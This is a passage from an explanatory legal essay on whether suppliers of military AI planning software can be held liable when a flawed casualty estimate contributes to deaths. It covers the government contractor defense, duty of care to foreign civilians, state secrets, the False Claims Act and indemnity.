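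The supplier would first have to show that the government had approved a precise specification. A contract can specify a model's inputs, displays and response time, but nobody writes down in advance the millions of numbers that training produces. That gap alone might not defeat the defense, because the condition is meant to establish that an officer considered the disputed feature. Here, that feature is the absence of hidden radars from the training data. If the Air Force reviewed the simulations and told the company to use them, the supplier could argue that the government had made the choice, even if the company had proposed them. If the company picked the simulations and the contract didn't mention them, the defense would probably fail.

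An accuracy target wouldn't solve the supplier's problem. Suppose the contract requires actual losses to fall within the software's predicted range in 90% of test cases. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, this target specifies a result and leaves the construction to the supplier. Passing the test would help the supplier argue that it had been careful, but failing would break the contract and put the supplier in a position like Fluor's. A target offers more protection if it reflects a deliberate trade-off and the suit challenges that choice, for example if officials agreed to more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed threats.

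The supplier must also have disclosed the dangers it knew about. If its engineers had found that the model greatly underestimated losses against enemies who hide their radars, the company would keep the defense only if it had told the government. A general notice that accuracy may fall outside the training data probably wouldn't be enough, because it would leave out the danger the company had found. One weakness of this condition is that it covers only what the supplier knows, so a company that never tests its model against hidden radars has nothing to disclose about them. The families could still argue that the company was negligent in not testing, but that argument would help them only if the defense failed for another reason.

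Judge Newman considered a suit in which the government approved a design, later learned that it was defective, and then bought replacement parts. The issue was whether that purchase protected the supplier from liability. The same issue would arise if the Air Force learned about the hidden radars and then renewed its software license.

A defect may also come from an error in production instead of the approved design. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have had to consider whether Boyle covers manufacturing defects. If the Air Force approved a set of simulations that included hidden radars, and a programming error dropped the radars before training, the software wouldn't match what the Air Force had approved.

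| What happened | Would the contractor defense probably work? |
|---|---|
| The company sold its standard product, and no official reviewed how it treats silent radars | No |
| The company met an accuracy target with training data it chose itself | No |
| The Air Force required simulations without hidden radars, after the company warned it of the danger | Yes |
| The Air Force required those simulations, but the company concealed test results that showed the danger | No |
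| The company left out a warning feature that the contract required | No |

If the supplier loses the defense, the families must still prove that it was negligent and that the error contributed to the deaths. The commander's written limit of four expected deaths would be important evidence. If a careful estimate would have been five, she would have rejected the plan. If her limit had been ten, she would probably have attacked anyway, and the supplier could argue that its error made no difference.

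Suppose the screen had warned her that the training data contained no hidden radars, and she went ahead with the attack anyway. The supplier could argue that she knowingly accepted the danger and that the attack was the military's own decision. That argument is strong if the warning was specific and she had time to act on it. But a warning to a commander ten minutes before an attack might come too late to count as a warning to the officials who bought the software, and it can't replace their approval of the design.

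The supplier might also have to pay the military's share of the damages. In his dissent in Hencely, Alito explained that under South Carolina law Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was also at fault, because Hencely can't collect from the military. In a state with that rule, a supplier that a jury found 20% responsible for $10 million in damages could owe the full $10 million.

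### Who can sue

Service members now have the clearest route to suing a supplier. They generally can't sue the government for injuries from their service, but in Boyle the Supreme Court declined to give suppliers the same protection. The VFW, a US veterans' organization, welcomed the Hencely ruling as restoring "a critical legal pathway" for injured troops. Some families had avoided dismissal of their suits before that ruling. In a case that reached the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, the trial judge had refused to dismiss claims by soldiers' survivors against the operator of a military charter plane.

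A contractor's own employees usually have to seek compensation through an administrative process under the Defense Base Act. The justices in Hencely noted that Congress had created no similar process for soldiers' claims against contractors.

Foreign civilians have fewer options. For decades some of them sued companies under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over certain violations of international law. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* ended modern human rights claims under the statute, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* explains.

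The ruling quickly affected another Abu Ghraib case. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, one of the companies in Saleh, to pay three former prisoners $3 million each in compensation and $11 million each in punitive damages, according to Just Security. The Fourth Circuit upheld the $42 million award in March 2026, but the same panel overturned it on August 28 (Zagaris, 2026, *4th Circuit Appellate Court Overturns $42 Million Abu Ghraib Jury Verdict*). *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Tech., Inc* (2026) gives the Cisco decision as the reason the court reheard the case.

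Foreign families can still try to sue under state law or the law of their own country. A supplier would then cite Koohi and argue that it owed no duty of care to people the military attacked. If judges apply Koohi broadly, that argument would cover children killed in a school that the military mistook for a base. But Reinhardt relied on the airliner having left a partly military airport, flown near a combat zone and failed to tell the Vincennes that it was civilian. Judges could therefore read Koohi more narrowly and exclude the children, since nothing similar is true of them. It is less clear whether Koohi covers neighbors who die in a strike on somebody else, because the military didn't direct force against them.

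### Secret evidence and political questions

A family with a valid claim may be unable to prove it. To show that an estimator was overconfident, lawyers would need its training data, its test results and records of past operations, much of which would be classified. The *state secrets privilege* lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. If a fair trial is impossible without that evidence, a judge may dismiss the case. In Hencely, the government hadn't ruled out using the privilege, even though the suit was about supervising a worker on a base.

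A supplier can also argue that the suit raises a political question. That argument ended the case over the Sudanese medicine factory, but it is far from certain to succeed. Reinhardt rejected it in the airliner case, partly because the families wanted only money. He reasoned that awarding damages for a past attack doesn't require judges to direct military operations. Perkins Coie, a law firm that defends manufacturers, says it has won early dismissals with both the political question and state secrets arguments. The firm was advertising its successes, so its account doesn't show how often such arguments fail.

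### Contract penalties, fraud and indemnity

The government can act against a supplier even when victims can't. If work doesn't meet the contract, the government can usually demand that the company correct it, reduce what it pays, or end the contract. But it may choose not to. Silberman noted that the government took no contractual action against either company in the Abu Ghraib case.

These remedies also depend on what the contract promises. An agreement to supply "advanced decision support" gives the Pentagon little to enforce. It could check a promise that, of the plans given an 80% to 90% chance of success, at least 75% will succeed. If only 100 of 200 such plans succeeded, the company would clearly have missed the target. To prove this, the Pentagon would need a record of each estimate and its outcome. The contract would also have to specify who bears the risk if the enemy changes tactics.

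Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government may owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. An honest mistake isn't fraud, so supplying an overconfident model wouldn't by itself violate the act. Reporting only the favorable tests might, if the missing results mattered to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so deliberate ignorance protects a supplier less than it does under Boyle. None of the money recovered under the act would compensate the dead aircrew's families.

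A supplier may instead persuade the government to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the Pentagon to *indemnify* contractors, or agree in advance to pay certain claims against them. Dover and McGovern (2007) list it first among the protections in their guide for government contractors. The standard clause covers only losses that insurance doesn't pay and that result from "unusually hazardous" risks defined in the contract. If the families won $30 million and insurance covered $10 million, the government would pay the other $20 million.

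The contractor defense ends the suit, so the families get nothing from the supplier. With indemnity they can collect, but the supplier has less financial reason to prevent the next error. It is unclear whether planning software counts as unusually hazardous, since a wrong number harms people only when someone acts on it.

Demand for such protection may grow. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defense contractors are likely to reconsider their prices and the risks they take. If they charge more to cover possible lawsuits, the government will pay for some of their mistakes through its contracts, as the majority in *Boyle* predicted.

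### What suppliers say about responsibility

After the Minab school strike, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for Maven's data or any flaws in it. A court would check whether the contract divided responsibility that way. If the contract left the military to check its own database, Palantir's position would be strong. If it required Maven to flag outdated records and Maven didn't, the company's failure would resemble Fluor's failure to supervise Nayeb, and an officer's final approval of the target wouldn't excuse it.

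Anthropic's warning about using its technology in fully autonomous weapons could later help the company show that the Pentagon knew about the general danger. But the warning barely covers software that only advises a commander, and she wouldn't learn from it that a particular program underestimates losses when the enemy hides its radars.

Fluor has said it will try to blame the military for the Bagram bombing, according to Alito's dissent in Hencely. A software supplier in that position would probably point to the commander who accepted the estimate, while she would say she had relied on the supplier's number. The Pentagon could prevent much of this dispute by stating in the contract who must test the estimates, who must report their errors and who must correct the data.
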